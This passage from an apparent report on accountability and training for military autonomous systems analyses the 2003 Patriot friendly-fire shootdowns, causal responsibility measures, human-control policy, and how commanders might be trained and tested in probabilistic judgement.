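Engineers also need a copy of the exact software. They can then replay the recorded data with one thing changed, such as the alert threshold, and see whether the alert would have sounded. A replay can't show how the operator would have responded.

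Some records are better for assigning blame than for explaining an accident. The software company Palantir advertises a military AI platform that keeps a secure record of what operators and the AI do. Devitt objects that Palantir's public material does not explain how operators can check the AI's output. If a log shows that an officer pressed "approve" at 14:03, but not what the officer could have checked by then, investigators can tell who gave approval but not why the error happened.

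### When each cause would have been enough

Step 3 is to check whether the outcome would have occurred without the event, which is the "but for" test that lawyers also use. The test gives the wrong answer when there were more causes than the outcome needed. Suppose a battery may fire only if at least two of three sources report a hostile missile, and all three wrongly do so. If any one source had been right, the other two reports would still have been enough for the battery to fire, so by this test none of the three errors caused the launch.

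The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with such cases in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). Investigators first write a model that lists the relevant variables, such as each source's report, and the rules by which they affect one another. Put simply, an event is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other variables under which the outcome depends on the event. With the others set that way, the outcome still happens if the event does, but not if the event is changed.
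3. The event contains nothing superfluous.

An analyst can test whether the first source's error was a cause by changing the second source to "correct". The first and third are still wrong, so the battery still fires. If the analyst then corrects the first source as well, only the third is wrong and the battery does not fire. The first source's error was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so were the other two errors.

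Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this into a number in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004):

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on the event. An event that was not a cause has a degree of 0. If all three sources were wrong, one other source had to change before the launch depended on any single error, so k is 1 and each error has a degree of 1/2. If exactly two were wrong, correcting either would have prevented the launch, so k is 0 and each error has a degree of 1.

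The degrees add up to 1.5 in the first case and 2 in the second, so they are not shares of a whole. They also depend on the causal model. Suppose all three sources were wrong, but the third was a command centre that repeated whatever the first reported. Correcting the first also corrects the third, which leaves one wrong report and no launch. The first source's degree rises from 1/2 to 1, while the other two stay at 1/2. Investigators who don't know which sources relied on which can't calculate the right figure.

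The degree of responsibility does not measure fault either. A source that makes the same mistake on two days gets a lower score on the day when more of the other sources are also wrong. The degree also does not depend on what anyone could have known. To account for this, Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which averages a person's degree of responsibility over the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was.

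Suppose an operator believes that 1% of tracks like the one on the screen are friendly aircraft, and that launching at one would carry a degree of responsibility of 1. The operator's degree of blame for shooting down a friendly aircraft is then 0.01. If somebody had shown the operator test results that put the share of friendly aircraft at 20%, the degree of blame would be 0.20. Withholding those results therefore lowers the operator's blame without changing how far the operator caused the outcome. The degree of blame also doesn't account for whether the operator should have asked for the results, how much time there was, or how much harm a real missile would have done.

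Accidents with several people and machines usually involve many decisions, each of which changes the next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2025) separates an action's effect through later decisions from its effect through changes in the surroundings. It then divides the effect through later decisions among the people or machines that made them. The paper tests this method on a simple simulated world and a simulator of sepsis treatment. An investigator would need an equally good model of how a crew makes decisions, which few armed forces are likely to have.

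### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The soldiers thought it was coming straight at them and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

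The computer's classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that the Tornado matched them when it began its descent. The board thought they should have covered only the known Iraqi threat.

The second safeguard was the aircraft's transponder. The battery sent it an encrypted Mode 4 query and got no answer. The board concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is simpler and unencrypted, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

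The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated, not that the machine fired by itself. The soldiers had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms.

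For five of its eight contributory factors, the board indicated what difference the alternative would have made.

| Factor | The board's view of the alternative |
|---|---|
| The Tornado's transponder failed | A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch |
| The soldiers fired promptly | After a delay, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft |
| The battery was isolated | With a wider picture, the soldiers would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
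| The battery had no Mode 1 codes | The accident would have been less likely |
| Planners ignored the Patriot positions when they set the routes | The Tornado might have taken another route |

The other factors were the classification rules, rules of engagement too weak to prevent the mistake, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without identification.

The missing Mode 1 codes mattered only if the Tornado's transponder fault was confined to Mode 4, which weakens the finding about them. If a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft could not have answered a Mode 1 query even with the codes.

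A working transponder would have saved the aircraft, and a delay in firing probably would have too. If both judgements are right, the transponder's failure and the soldiers' decision each have a degree of responsibility of 1, so the formula gives no reason to single out either. US Central Command nevertheless attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In Britain, the junior defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

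The British emphasis is more useful, because transponders were bound to fail sometimes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in a region with about 60 Patriot batteries. If each battery had tracked each sortie once, there would have been nearly 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and an error rate of one in a million would have been enough to produce two or three mistakes. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists later improvements to satellite communications and to the software that classifies aircraft, both of which were problems on the British list.

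### The American F/A-18

Eleven days later, on 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for the battery itself. Each unit's report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

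John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, describes the order differently in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot needs a person's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Hawley writes that commanders wanted a second look at each target after the loss of the Tornado, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. When the missile track appeared, the tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the first available launcher fired automatically, so the precaution taken after the first accident contributed to the second.

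*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a CBS 11 report based largely on unnamed Army sources, also describes an automatic launch set off by an order to ready the launchers. If that account is right, nobody decided to fire, whereas according to Central Command, someone did so based on false information.

The accounts also differ on what was on the screen. According to the Post, the batteries misidentified a real aircraft. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the system misclassified the aircraft, but in 2017 he wrote that radar interference had created a false track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor found nothing there and locked on to the F/A-18. Better classification rules might have saved White if the batteries misidentified the aircraft, but if the track was false, the military needed to stop such tracks from appearing or teach crews to recognise them. A false track could also explain why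 several sources agreed, because interference may have affected both batteries.

Recordings might have settled these questions, but according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working. The Defense Science Board likewise found there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. The Tornado inquiry, however, had the aircraft's data recorder.

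Some of the causes date from well before the invasion. Riggs cites an internal Army report, which found that a battery in Jordan had already had problems with false tracks and that sharing this experience could have minimised the problem. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) begins with the designers, who automated the system without working out what its operators would have to do. Operational tests showed that it misclassified targets, but developers did not fully fix the fault and the findings did not reach training. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its users learned to trust it without question. The Army then trained crews in routine drills and put inexperienced people in key posts.

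Hawley's team drew on inquiry documents, interviews and observation. Their account is persuasive about why an accident was likely, but less so about why these two aircraft were hit, since crews with the same culture and training also intercepted nine Iraqi missiles. The "but for" test is hard to apply to a culture because nobody can say exactly what would have replaced it.

The US Navy had a similar accident two decades later. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* (2025). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic.

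### Who gets the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that after accidents with automated systems, people may assign responsibility to someone who had little control over the machine. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame, which protects the technology and, often, the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

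A military version is Devitt's "cooked apple", a good soldier whom the armed forces have put in an impossible position. Others may blame such soldiers unfairly, or the soldiers may blame themselves and suffer lasting psychological harm, known as moral injury. The phrase builds on the political scientist Neta Crawford's discussion of "bad apples", soldiers who deliberately do wrong, and "mad apples", soldiers who have lost the ability to judge what they are doing.

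Devitt's main example is civilian. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software repeatedly changed how it classified her, and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had made the system less sensitive because of false alarms, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The remaining test driver was on her phone. A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Devitt incorrectly writes that a judge held her solely liable.

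Elish's description only partly fits the driver. Decades of research had shown that people stop paying attention to machines that rarely fail, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have kept her alert. But unlike the Tornado's crew, she had an obvious way to reduce the risk, which was to put down the phone. She is still responsible for not doing so, even though Uber also made mistakes.

Officially, nobody took the blame for the shootdown, so the Patriot soldiers are a poor example of people who did. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation reflected hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome overestimate how clear the evidence was at the time. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted, although its investigation had found breaches of standard launch procedures,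 according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible either.

Riggs reports that another Patriot battery initially heard that the Tornado's dead crew were to blame, and news stories said the crew had failed to switch on their transponder. The British board later concluded that the navigator had not switched the transponder off, and that the crew did not know it was faulty.

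Nobody was punished, but that does not mean responsibility was assigned to the right people. The soldiers acted on the system's output and their training, while the people who knew about the test results had years to act on them. By Devitt's definitions, a person was reckless if they saw that the misclassifications could kill friendly aircrew, had the authority to act and did nothing. Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992. He has an interest in showing that he was right, and armies receive many warnings of things that never happen. But an investigating warrant officer told him that his old paper had predicted everything that happened.

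Crawford argues that armed forces, as well as individuals, can be morally responsible. Devitt adopts this as a premise but acknowledges the objection that an organisation cannot feel guilt. Blaming "the Army" is also an easy way to avoid holding any particular person responsible. The investigators still have to find out who received the test reports, who had the duty to pass them on and who approved the automatic mode.

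### Whether training makes blame fair

If ignorance excuses people, training seems to remove the excuse only when it covered the fact that mattered and the person had the time and information to use it. Under those conditions, a tactical director who had learned that readying the launchers in automatic mode would fire them would be more blameworthy than one who had never heard of it. A certificate from a Patriot course doesn't show that an officer was taught this fact or was able to act on it.

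*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes how engineers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better, then leave a person to notice when the machine is wrong. The paper considers it nearly impossible for people to do this reliably, though it says better design and training would reduce the risk. In 2017, Hawley wrote that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that he was no longer sure what adequate training would mean. If he is right, an armed force that trains people for this job and punishes them when they fail has made blame easier to assign but not much fairer.

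There is some evidence that a crew could do better. According to Riggs, another Patriot battery about 100 miles further south nearly shot down the second F/A-18 on the same mission. Its officers had orders to launch, but they examined the flight data first and held fire. A display could show whether a target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The battery that killed White had the same display, but its missiles launched before anyone could check. The officers further south had more time, so the comparison does not show that they were more skilled.

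The next day, the battery that had killed White saw 15 missile tracks at once while it was out of contact with the command centre. It had authority to fire, but its officers did not trust the system and held back. Their formal training was the same as the day before, but they now knew the system could be wrong.

Before blaming a trained operator, investigators could put other crews with the same training in the same situation, without telling them the outcome. If nine crews in ten hold fire, the operator probably fell short of a standard that people can meet. If nine in ten shoot, the training did not enable crews to make the right decision, and the people who set up the job bear more of the responsibility. The crews must have the same displays, orders and time to decide. They must also not suspect that the test is about false alarms, because crews who know this will hold fire more often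 than crews who expect a chemical attack.

### Human control or human command

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants people to control the use of force directly. Devitt reports its 2021 position that people must supervise autonomous weapons effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select human targets and apply force to them. Patriot is designed to hit missiles and aircraft, so the relevant requirement is supervision.

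The Tornado's loss shows why the word "effectively" matters. People were watching the screen and decided to launch, but they had a minute to decide, the symbol they saw was misleading, and they had no direct link to headquarters. Counting that as human control would set a very low standard. Hawley complains that, in practice, officials have treated the American requirement for "positive human control" as met by little more than someone's presence at the controls.

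Devitt replies to the ICRC that command can keep people responsible without constant direct control, provided they decide in advance what the machine may do. The Patriot cases partly support her, because people chose the broad classification rules and the automatic mode before any track appeared, when there was time to think. A commander who had rehearsed the standby arrangement in a simulator might well have learned what an order to ready the launchers would do.

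Schraagen argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that such weapons are never fully autonomous, because they act within limits that people set, and that this makes meaningful human control possible. He also notes that close-range naval defence guns will destroy friendly targets that match their criteria. The Tornado likewise matched the criteria of the system that shot it down, so the value of setting limits in advance depends on how good the limits are.

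Devitt's scheme also depends on the commander receiving honest information. If Patriot's test results had never reached the officer who signed an advance control directive, the directive would have moved the moral crumple zone from the operator to that officer. The directive's list of each person's responsibilities would help investigators only if it also recorded what that person knew.

The war also showed that very strict control can stop a weapon from doing its job. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire without specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get approval first, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. The batteries fired no more missiles at friendly aircraft or at anything else, and by luck Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

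## Training commanders in these skills

The Patriot crews had passed their Army's training before they shot down two friendly aircraft. Governments have since promised to train the people who use autonomous systems, but they have not specified what a trained person must be able to do.

### What governments have promised

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy contains the broadest promise on training. The United States launched this non-binding statement in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states agree that they should train anyone who uses a military AI system or approves its use. The training should help people understand the system's capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements that suit the situation, and should reduce the risk of automation bias. It would apply to an officer who signs an advance control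 directive, since that officer approves the system's use.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, goes a little further by requiring training that helps operators and commanders understand how a weapon's autonomy works and what its limits are in realistic conditions. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). That deadline passed in early September, so the 2023 wording may no longer apply.

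A UN group of government experts agreed in 2023 that states should, where necessary, give operators appropriate training and instructions. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva gave the group two years to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN wording on training is not binding until states adopt such an instrument.

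An army could claim to meet any of these commitments with a one-hour lecture on a machine's limits, because there is no agreed measure of "enough" understanding or "appropriate" training.

The need for a measure is growing. In its April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine, the Pentagon envisaged "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Patriot crews were doing that kind of monitoring in 2003, and Army researchers studied why the crews' training had not prepared them for it.

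### Why drill did not prepare Patriot crews

Psychologists call this job supervisory control. A person gives a computer its settings, watches its reports as it runs the process, and intervenes when something goes wrong. Hawley and colleagues argue that a crew controls the weapon only if it decides whether to fire through conscious problem-solving, rather than simply accepting the machine's recommendation.

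The Army had trained crews to fight air battles much as it trained them to set up launchers. Setting up a launcher has a fixed order of steps, so an instructor can time the crew and count mistakes, but in an air battle two crews can reach the right decision by different routes. A trainee could therefore pass every item on the checklist and still be "clueless" about the battle, as Hawley and colleagues put it. Instructors also tended to increase the difficulty so slowly that trainees avoided mistakes they could have learned from.

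Hawley and colleagues warn that adding the failures of 2003 to the training would teach crews to recognise those failures without preparing them any better for different ones. Any scenario also loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start playing to win. A crew that ran two scenarios a day for 40 weeks would therefore need more than 130 different scenarios.

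Automation makes the job harder to learn. Someone who tracks aircraft by hand can start with one aircraft and work up to twenty, but an automated system does most of the work from the first day. It also filters out raw data that a beginner needs in order to learn what a normal track looks like. Hawley and colleagues leave open whether trainees should start on less automated equipment.

They propose a long apprenticeship under people who are expert at the job and can also teach. Trainees would learn how reliable the system is, why it fails and in which situations, so that they would know when to trust it. Crews would train together, using methods airlines developed to improve cockpit teamwork. After each exercise, the instructor would say whether a decision was right and explain why it was good or bad. The Army would also create a specialist career like that of its warrant officer pilots,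 who keep flying while other officers move on to staff jobs.

All this takes time, and Hawley and colleagues found in 2006 that the US Army allowed much less of it than two comparable organisations.

| Job | Approximate time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | 8 months |
| US Patriot control assistant | 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller (en route) | 28 to 40 months |

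The longer periods are closer to a general estimate that a beginner needs 5,000 hours of supervised practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. But Hawley and colleagues do not compare the mistakes of Israeli and American crews, so their figures do not show that longer training prevents shootdowns. They also did not test the training they propose, and they are unsure whether even well-prepared operators could reliably tell when to distrust the machine.

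They also deal with the people at the console, who may have a minute to decide. An officer preparing a directive for the survey vessel has days or weeks and can consult an engineer. That officer can manage with far fewer than 5,000 hours of practice, but still needs to know how the vessel fails.

### What later research adds

Training had changed less than Hawley hoped. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, found that the Army still taught and assessed Patriot operation mainly as a set of procedures. They interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including crew members, trainers and evaluators, and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the most harmful.

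| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failure to combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role | 5.1 |
| Fixation on one piece of information | 4.8 |
| Losing track of the system's operating mode | 4.3 |
| Difficulty identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| Doing two jobs at once | 2.8 |

The top result supports Devitt's view that a commander has to know the machine. Many soldiers said they learned how the system worked by studying it themselves, especially on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment.

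Most of them ranked automation bias low, saying the Army's warnings had ensured that crews would not simply obey the system. Their answer is weak evidence that the warnings worked, because people who defer to a machine without noticing would say the same. The warrant officers, who specialise in the system, were more worried about automation bias than the others, but the groups were too small to compare reliably.

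Drzymala and colleagues suggest seven changes, including teaching soldiers why the system behaves as it does and training them in each other's jobs before deployment. They did not test these changes. They also note that sustained attention is hard to practise at home. Crews on deployment work shifts of 12 to 24 hours, but in training they seldom have to watch a screen for long.

Research on teams that include more capable AI is at an earlier stage. In 2021, the US National Academies listed the studies that such training would need, and put work on adjusting people's expectations of autonomous teammates six to ten years in the future. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) treated designing a simulated task for experiments as the first step. They surveyed 12 colleagues with military experience, who wanted a task with large amounts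 of incoming data, complex decisions and several teams working together. Five of the 12 said, in effect, that they did not know how the command teams that inspired the task were organised. The survey may help researchers design a better experiment, but it contains no evidence about which training works.

Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues (2024), in *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, offer a more detailed plan from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. It is for soldiers who operate a swarm of surveillance drones, and it has three phases:

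1. The soldiers learn which tasks the drones can do alone in four settings, from simple and stable to complex and fast-changing.
2. They see how the drones' need for help changes when one setting turns into another, for example when civilians appear near a military target.
3. They plan and run simulated missions, choose how closely to work with the drones, and learn whether they chose well.

The plan is sensible because it teaches people to anticipate when they will need to help a machine, instead of waiting for it to fail. But the paper reports no results, and the experiment it outlines would vary how automated and how autonomous a decision aid is, which would not test the training. To do that, the researchers would have to compare soldiers who had received the training with soldiers who had not.

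### A possible course

No published experiment has tested a complete course for commanders of autonomous forces. Existing proposals and the experiments on feedback suggest that training should start with concepts and end with the actual machine.

Teaching the concepts, which include base rates, calibration, causal chains, the law and how to read a test report, could take a week. The school has to decide whether officers should see the machines at work before learning them. The US aviation authority noticed that trainee air traffic controllers who had spent time at a control centre before their formal training learned faster and dropped out less often. Those trainees may have been keener to begin with, but a few days with a working unit would be a small commitment.

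Officers would then judge many short cases. In each, they might see a detector's report of a vehicle and the local base rate, estimate the chance that the vehicle is military, decide whether to report it, and then learn whether it was military. At two minutes each, 200 cases would take less than seven hours.

It is hard to decide how often the machine should be wrong. At a realistic error rate of 3%, the 200 cases would include only about six errors, too few for officers to see a pattern. At 20% they would include 40, but officers might start to expect errors everywhere and reject good advice. Instructors could raise the rate, tell officers they have done so, and finish with a block of cases at the realistic rate.

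Feedback on single cases can also teach the wrong lesson. An officer who reports a contact as military when the chance is only 27% may be right by luck. Instructors should show officers the best available estimate of the probability alongside what the contact actually was, and score them over the whole set of cases.

In the next stage, officers would draft a directive and watch a simulated machine carry it out in normal time. Working alone at first would show them gaps in their own knowledge that an engineer or lawyer might otherwise fill without their noticing. They could then revise the directive with a team. At least one run should be at the machine's real speed, so that officers learn how little of it they could supervise.

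After that, instructors would start causing the machines to fail, because real failures are too rare for training. If a vessel fails on one voyage in 1,000, an officer who simulates 100 ordinary voyages has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. But if every exercise contains a failure, officers will simply search for it, so some exercises should contain none. Others should include behaviour that looks wrong but is right, such as a survey vessel stopping in clear weather because it has lost its position fix.

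Finally, officers would work with the actual system, because a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody knows about. The survey vessel could start with short trips close to a crewed boat. Officers would write down what they expect it to do, then compare that with its log. They should also stand at least one long, dull watch to see how their attention fades.

Ideally, each officer would then serve under somebody who already commands such a force. The first commanders of a new force will have no such mentor, and may have to learn from test engineers and experienced operators.

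### Who needs how much

Few people in an armed force need the whole course. The amount depends on what they decide and how quickly.

| Role | What the person must be able to do | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who signs a directive | Explain where the machine fails and when it stops, and check its orders in simulation | The whole course, on that machine |
| Officer who supervises a fast weapon | Recognise a doubtful target within seconds | The whole course, then a long apprenticeship |
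| Senior leader | Question a summary of the machine's main decisions and limits | A few days of concepts and one exercise |
| Operator | Notice when the machine is not working properly | A course on the equipment, repeated after major updates |
| Technician | Check the software against new data and explain what an update changed | Months of technical training and regular practice |
| Purchasing official | Judge a supplier's test results and demand a usable simulator | Concepts and test methods |

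Senior leaders need some training because a summary can leave out an important fault. For example, Patriot's test findings did not reach the people who trained its crews.

Cruickshank (2023), in *An AI-Ready Military Workforce*, argues that the military should have far fewer people at each higher level of technical skill. Most personnel will only use AI systems, some will maintain them, and very few will design them. Expertise is also expensive, and experts lose it if they have too little work that needs it. He compares this structure to military medicine, in which every soldier learns first aid, medics and physician assistants know more, and a few surgeons work at the main hospital.

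Suppose a force has 1,000 officers who may deal with autonomous systems, and 40,000 hours to train them. If it divides the time equally, each officer gets 40 hours, which is enough for the concepts and the short judgements but not for learning a particular machine. It could instead divide the same hours by role, giving 900 officers ten hours each, 90 future signatories 250 hours each and ten specialists 850 hours each. The 90 signatories would then have more than six weeks to learn the machines they will answer for.

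The comparison with medicine is weak because a wounded soldier does not have to judge the surgeon's work, while an officer who signs a directive has to decide whether to accept an engineer's assurance. Uneven training is therefore safe only if the force bars officers from signing until they have completed the longer course. Otherwise, an officer with ten hours of training may take over a directive when the officer who signed it falls ill or changes jobs.

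### Courses and new units in 2026

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the largest new organisation for uncrewed forces, an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems for the whole American military. Each service will also set up its own command under it, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

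*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a timetable dated 30 November. The planning team was to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December, and the Pentagon is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The new command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The milestones Vincent lists do not include a training course, and the official mission statement focuses on quickly building and sustaining affordable uncrewed systems.

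The US Navy created an enlisted specialism in robotics in 2024, and the Army announced an officer specialism in AI and machine learning in December 2025. These career fields could do a lot for training, because people who stay in robotics for years could become the experienced instructors that a new force lacks, much as Hawley and colleagues wanted for air defence. But specialists will not command every mixed force. A colonel who has spent 20 years in the infantry may have robotic vehicles in the brigade, and a separate career field could make it easier to assume that somebody else understands them.

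Courses for other officers have mostly dealt with AI in general. Cruickshank described two American examples in 2023. An advanced course for intelligence warrant officers showed them what AI failures look like and asked them to find a problem in their own work that AI might solve. An experimental course called "Lead AI" was intended to make senior leaders aware of what AI can do. Staff colleges have since added wargames with language models, but these give officers practice in planning with software and don't require them to authorise a machine that will be out of contact.

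### Fading skills, new software and limited hours

Officers will forget much of what they learn if they seldom use it, and a commander may write only one or two directives a year. The Israeli Patriot force dealt with this by giving its crews regular practical examinations after they qualified. Anyone who failed was automatically taken off alert duty. Commanders could take a similar examination shortly before each deployment. None of the research on supervisory control described here measured how quickly the skills fade, so it is unknown how often commanders would need a full refresher.

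Officers also have to keep up with changes to the software. Puscas (2022) writes in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that systems that go on learning after delivery need additional training courses and methods. After each update, engineers could rerun the 56 scenarios that the survey commander examined and pick out those in which the vessel now behaves differently. The commander would need to review only those. If there were five, this would take less than two hours, compared with 19 for the full set. The rerun would miss any change that affects only situations outside the 56.

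Training may also fail to carry over from the classroom to the job. *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* (Anania, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020) lists this among the well-documented problems with automation in aircraft. Changing posts causes a related problem. An American air traffic controller who moves to another centre has to start on-the-job training again, although experienced controllers may finish it faster. This suggests that some of their skill is general and some is specific to one centre. An officer who moves from survey vessels to ground vehicles will probably still be able to reason about base rates, but will have to learn from the beginning how the new machine fails.

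At a staff college that teaches for 30 hours a week over 40 weeks, a 250-hour course would take up about a fifth of the year and displace other teaching. Chambers and colleagues, who put a commander's experience and judgement above technology, would probably object if that time came out of tactics.

A college could avoid most of the conflict by putting unreliable machines into exercises it already runs and reserving the long course for officers who are about to command an autonomous force. Those officers would use their skills before they forgot them, and on the version of the software they had studied. The military would have to choose them months in advance and leave them in the post long enough to justify the training.

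## Testing whether a commander has these skills

An officer can complete a 250-hour course without learning much from it. Devitt wants armed forces to assess commanders in training and again in after-action reviews. She suggests testing probabilistic reasoning, memory and decision-making, along with abilities specific to a scenario. She does not design the tests, but there is an obvious way to test most of her five abilities. It is harder to prevent people who lack an ability from passing the test for it.

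### Probability judgements

In the simplest test, an officer reads a list of statements and estimates the chance that each is true. In Friedman's surveys of NATO officials, reported in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, running the survey, processing the answers and giving everyone individual feedback took only about 20 minutes per group. Friedman could score the statements about current facts immediately, whereas a forecast may take years to score. For a commander, the statements could be about sensor contacts. The officer would see the detector's report, the weather and the local base rate, and estimate the chance that the contact is military.

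Examiners should not score calibration alone, because an officer who gives the base rate for every contact is perfectly calibrated. If 30 of 100 contacts are military, an officer who answers 30% each time would have a Brier score of 0.21, so the pass mark has to be well below that.

An officer can also pass by being coached simply to move every answer towards 50%. This usually improves the score, as it would have for most of Friedman's officials, without improving the officer's judgement of the evidence. Examiners can detect this by checking how often the officer gave a higher probability to a true statement than to a false one, because moving every answer towards 50% does not change their order.

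Friedman and colleagues found that having to state probabilities as numbers made the least accurate officials more overconfident. Officers should therefore practise giving percentages before the test, or it will partly measure their unfamiliarity with the format.

### How many judgements a fair test needs

Suppose two officers each say "90%" many times. The first is right 90% of the time in the long run and the second only 80%. In a short test, luck can easily hide the difference. The standard error measures how far luck typically moves a score from its long-run value:

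standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ number of judgements)

With 20 judgements, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points, so the 10-point gap between the officers is only 1.5 standard errors. With 100 judgements, the standard error falls to 3 points and the gap is 3.3 standard errors. The table shows how this affects the results when the pass mark is roughly halfway between the two officers' expected scores.

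| Judgements at 90% | Gap in standard errors | Correct answers needed to pass | Chance that the well-calibrated officer fails | Chance that the overconfident officer passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 17 | 13% | 41% |
| 50 | 2.4 | 43 | 12% | 19% |
| 100 | 3.3 | 86 | 7% | 8% |

All 100 judgements have to be at 90%, and an officer who uses the whole scale might need to answer 500 questions to give that many. Comparing the officer's average confidence with the share of correct answers over the whole test takes fewer questions. If confidence averages 75%, about 200 answers are enough to show a 10-point gap as clearly as 100 answers at 90%. The drawback is that overconfidence in some answers can cancel out underconfidence in others.

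A short test is still enough to catch gross overconfidence. An officer who is right only 57% of the time when 90% confident, like the officials Friedman studied, would get at least 17 out of 20 such answers right less than once in 100 attempts.

These figures assume that the judgements are independent. If 40 of the contacts come from one foggy morning, a single wrong assumption about fog can distort all 40 answers, so they provide much less evidence of the commander's skill than 40 independent judgements would.

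### Which machine reports to believe

To test how well an officer judges a detector's reports, examiners could collect 200 reports, 160 that they know are right and 40 that they know are wrong. The officer sees each report with the picture, the weather and the detector's test record, and decides whether to accept it.

If 80% of the reports in a test are right, an officer who accepts them all will make the right decision 80% of the time. Examiners should therefore score decisions on right and wrong reports separately and set a minimum for each. An officer who accepts everything will then fail, with 100% on the right reports but zero on the wrong ones.

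Even 40 wrong reports are a small sample. An officer who rejects 28 of them (70%) could plausibly have a long-run rejection rate anywhere from 55% to 82%.

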